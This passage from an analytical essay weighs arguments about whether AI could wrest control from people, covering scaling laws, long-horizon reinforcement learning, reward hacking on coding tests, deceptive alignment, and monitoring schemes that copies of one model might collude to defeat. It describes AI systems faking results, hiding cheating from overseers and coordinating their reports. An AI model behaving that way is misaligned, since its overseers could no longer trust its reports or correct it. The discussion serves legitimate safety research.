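Later evidence supports their caution. One obvious method is to train a new model on another model's output for a narrow task. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal far more often, although the lists did not mention them. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same or a very similar starting model, so developers may be able to avoid it. But it shows that training on output from a narrow task can also pass on traits unrelated to that task.

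Claim 3 is that there may be hard limits on what a given amount of data and computing power can achieve, so an AI could not improve itself indefinitely by rewriting its own code. The evidence is a set of regularities called scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) fitted this one to the error that language models make when they predict text:

error = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

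Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the amount of training text, measured in tokens (short pieces of words). The first term is an estimate of irreducible error. Halving the second term requires a model nearly eight times as large, and halving the third requires about twelve times as much text.

This means that progress takes a lot of computing power, but the formula describes one way of building models. Christiano replied that research keeps reducing the computing power needed, and suggested as a conservative estimate that doubling the research effort cuts it by a factor of four. Edelman answered that better designs seem to save a constant proportion of the computing power without changing the exponents. Both can be right. If resources matter most, people who control most of the world's computers have an advantage over a rogue AI, but if one side found a large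 enough saving, it could still overcome the other's modest lead in hardware.

### Does the learning signal fade?

Barak and Edelman argue in Claim 4 that dead ends make reinforcement learning exponentially harder as the number of actions before the reward grows. They infer in Claim 5 that developers will train powerful systems on short-term objectives.

Whether the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of a sequence depends on how much the learner finds out from each failure. Imagine a lock with 20 dials of ten digits each. Someone who guesses at random and learns only whether the lock opened has one chance in 10²⁰ on each attempt. If the same lock shows which dial was the first wrong one, a systematic person needs at most 181 attempts.

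Ruosong Wang, Simon Du and colleagues (2020) proved a much more general result in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* The number of practice runs needed to find a nearly optimal strategy can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the horizon, although other researchers had conjectured that it must grow much faster. The proof constructs a limited set of strategies that includes one close to the best, then uses the same recorded runs to evaluate all of them.

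The theorem assumes a fixed number of situations, rules that never change, and a total reward that stays within the same range however long the run lasts. Under these assumptions, a long run passes through the same situations repeatedly, so the learner can reuse what it learned early on. But a company rarely faces the same situation twice. The theorem therefore refutes the idea that length alone makes learning hard, but it is little help to an AI learning to run a country.

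Recent results also count against Claim 4. In 2022 Barak and Edelman could write that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers. During training, the model's success rate on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from about 16% to over 70%, and its reasoning grew to thousands of tokens per problem.

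This worked because the model started at 16%. Ordinary training on text had already made it good enough to succeed fairly often, so there was something to reward. Developers can repeat the process with longer tasks. If a model completes half of all one-hour tasks and its risk of failure per hour stays constant, it will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from. Once training has raised that to a half, developers can move on to four-hour tasks. Eleven doublings would take them from an hour to a full working year. The growth of task time horizons in 2025 and 2026 fits this pattern, although companies publish little about how they train their agents.

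Developers can therefore overcome the fading signal step by step for engineering-type tasks, but feedback on strategic decisions remains as slow and scarce as before.

Claim 5 has held up better, since developers still begin by training language models to predict the next token. Barak and Edelman add that AI will learn most of its abilities during this training, and comparatively little on the job. They estimate that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens a year and that a future AI would train on a trillion, which they equate with 5 million years of work. Their figures actually give 500,000 years, which is still long enough to support their argument.

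### Do short tasks produce short-term goals?

In Claim 6, Barak and Edelman argue that short-term training will reliably produce a particular long-term goal only if that goal is correlated with, or causally connected to, doing well in training. Their example is GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. A model with the goal of making its whole output as predictable as possible could write "blah" over and over. The first few repetitions would be very unlikely, but after about ten the next one would be almost certain. GPT-3 does not do this, because its training rewarded it for predicting one token at a time in text that people had written.

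They expect the same of an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score for it, and then earn high scores on everything afterwards. They argue that it won't, because training rewards each task separately.

The training in the GPT-3 example is now only the first stage. When developers reward an agent for the outcome of a task that lasts hours, the agent has reason to accept an early loss for a later gain within that task. This extends the objective's horizon but doesn't refute Claim 6, because the agent still has no reason to sacrifice one task for the next.

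A model might also learn to pursue the reward itself. Suppose developers reward a coding model whenever its code passes a test. It could learn to write good code, or to do whatever makes the test report a pass. Both habits earn the same reward until somebody checks the code another way.

The second habit would fit Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI would maximize the objective it was trained on, but it would harm their human chief executive. Even without any goal beyond the current task, an AI adviser optimizing for a high score might recommend whatever looked good to the person or program grading it.

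More varied training could favor habits that help with many kinds of task. If 1,000 rounds of training are spread over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced about ten times, while a habit that helps with all of them, as seeking reward might, can be reinforced up to 1,000 times.

A goal can apply to every task without being long-term. A model could aim for a high score on its current task and have no goals beyond it. To threaten the human-led firm in the way Barak and Edelman have in mind, the model would need a goal that concerns future scores or some other long-term outcome.

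### Christiano's two routes to long-term goals

Christiano thought Barak and Edelman had considered only one reason powerful AI might have long-term goals, namely that people would want its help with long-term plans. In the comments, he described two ways such goals could appear without anyone wanting them.

The first begins with developers who reward AI for results. Some systems learn to make the results look better than they are. The developers discover this weeks later and train the AI not to do it. The AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds of cheating that people eventually discover. In the second case, the correction has taught the AI to plan further ahead, because it now has to consider what people will find out later. Christiano guessed in 2022 that there was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

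Edelman objected that companies would notice an AI faking its results, because it would hurt them much as a dishonest employee does. Christiano agreed that such faking would be costly and annoying, but feared that companies would quickly retrain the AI to remove the visible problem without fixing the cause.

Barak suggested dividing the work among separate systems, for example by rewarding one AI for writing code and another for finding faults in it. Christiano thought this might work while the gap between people and AI was small. If the gap became large, the people in charge would be like laypeople trying to settle an argument between two senior engineers. The chief executive in the thought experiment would face this problem every day.

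Christiano's second route, which researchers call deceptive alignment, starts with an AI that happens to acquire a long-term goal during training. If it understands its situation, it has a reason to perform well, because poor performance would lead the developers to change it. Many different long-term goals would therefore produce the same good behaviour, so training would not select against them. He estimated about a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem, soon enough to matter and resistant to simple fixes.

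Edelman found this plausible but speculative. He argued that an AI that simply learned to do its tasks well would probably score better than one that had to work out each time why doing so served some distant goal. He also argued that their second hypothesis would be true only if deception arose extremely consistently, since otherwise people could use the systems that didn't deceive. Christiano answered that people might not be able to tell which systems those were.

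Neither route requires AI to plan further ahead than people can. An AI with ordinary foresight and superhuman short-term skills could hide its mistakes from the people who use it, so Christiano's objection holds even if Claim 1 is correct. The objection also undermines the defence that Barak and Edelman rely on. If people need AI to protect them from other AI, and most of these systems have goals of their own, the systems meant to protect people might join the attack.

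Christiano agreed in 2022 that AI would more likely than not leave people in charge. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 10–20%, depending on the definition, but still considered it the largest single source of existential risk.

### Has Barak changed his mind?

Barak now works on OpenAI's alignment team as well as teaching at Harvard. He expects much faster progress than he did in 2022, when the essay referred to breakthroughs over the next few decades. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicted that AI would match humans in general technical ability within two to four years and surpass them in a growing number of ways at about the same time.

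He still thinks people could survive a hostile superintelligence, but his argument now rests on the balance of power. His example is North Korea, which is poor and isolated today but might have ruled the world if it had been moved, with its weapons, 200 years into the past. He argues that the damage a hostile AI could do similarly depends on how much computing power it has compared with the AI systems that protect people. He accepts that humanity would be doomed if the hostile AI were the only superintelligence.

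The comparison depends on the other AI systems being on people's side. North Korea's neighbours do not share its aims, but copies of one AI model might share the same aims, and a few companies supply most of the leading models. Barak therefore needs a reason to expect that AI systems will not cooperate against their users.

He gives one in his July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory. He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment". They may misread an instruction, cheat on a task or break obvious rules to finish it, but their failures stay related to the task and they do not secretly pursue a separate goal. People can then have one model monitor another, even a copy of itself, because each will basically do the job it was given. The monitor can also be the stronger model.

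If ten monitors each have an independent 70% chance of noticing a problem, all of them will miss it only about six times in a million. Copies of one model probably share some blind spots, so they would all miss it more often than that. If they all pursued the same hidden goal, extra monitors would be useless. Barak makes this point himself in a LessWrong comment, saying that if 100 monitors watched one agent, all 101 could decide together what to report.

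He writes in Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models have also been better aligned, but that alignment has not improved fast enough to match the higher stakes. In the July essay, he expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI helps to build its successors, because he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to stay the same. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink.

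Barak does not seem to have returned to the 2022 essay directly or withdrawn Claim 1. He still concludes that people can keep control, but his recent argument would work just as well if AI were much better than people at long-range planning. It would fail if AI systems shared lasting goals, whereas in 2022 he expected the limits of prediction to protect people even from an AI with long-term goals.

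He says two developments would undermine his confidence in monitoring. One is evidence that models have persistent long-term goals of their own, which stay the same whether a model is acting or monitoring. The other is developers switching from many separate agents, each with limited information, to a single AI that talks to everyone and remembers everything. He thinks that switch would be a bad idea, but an AI that read all of Amazon's data and coordinated all its divisions would be very close to such a system. If the commenter is right about how much that AI would earn, companies will want to build one.
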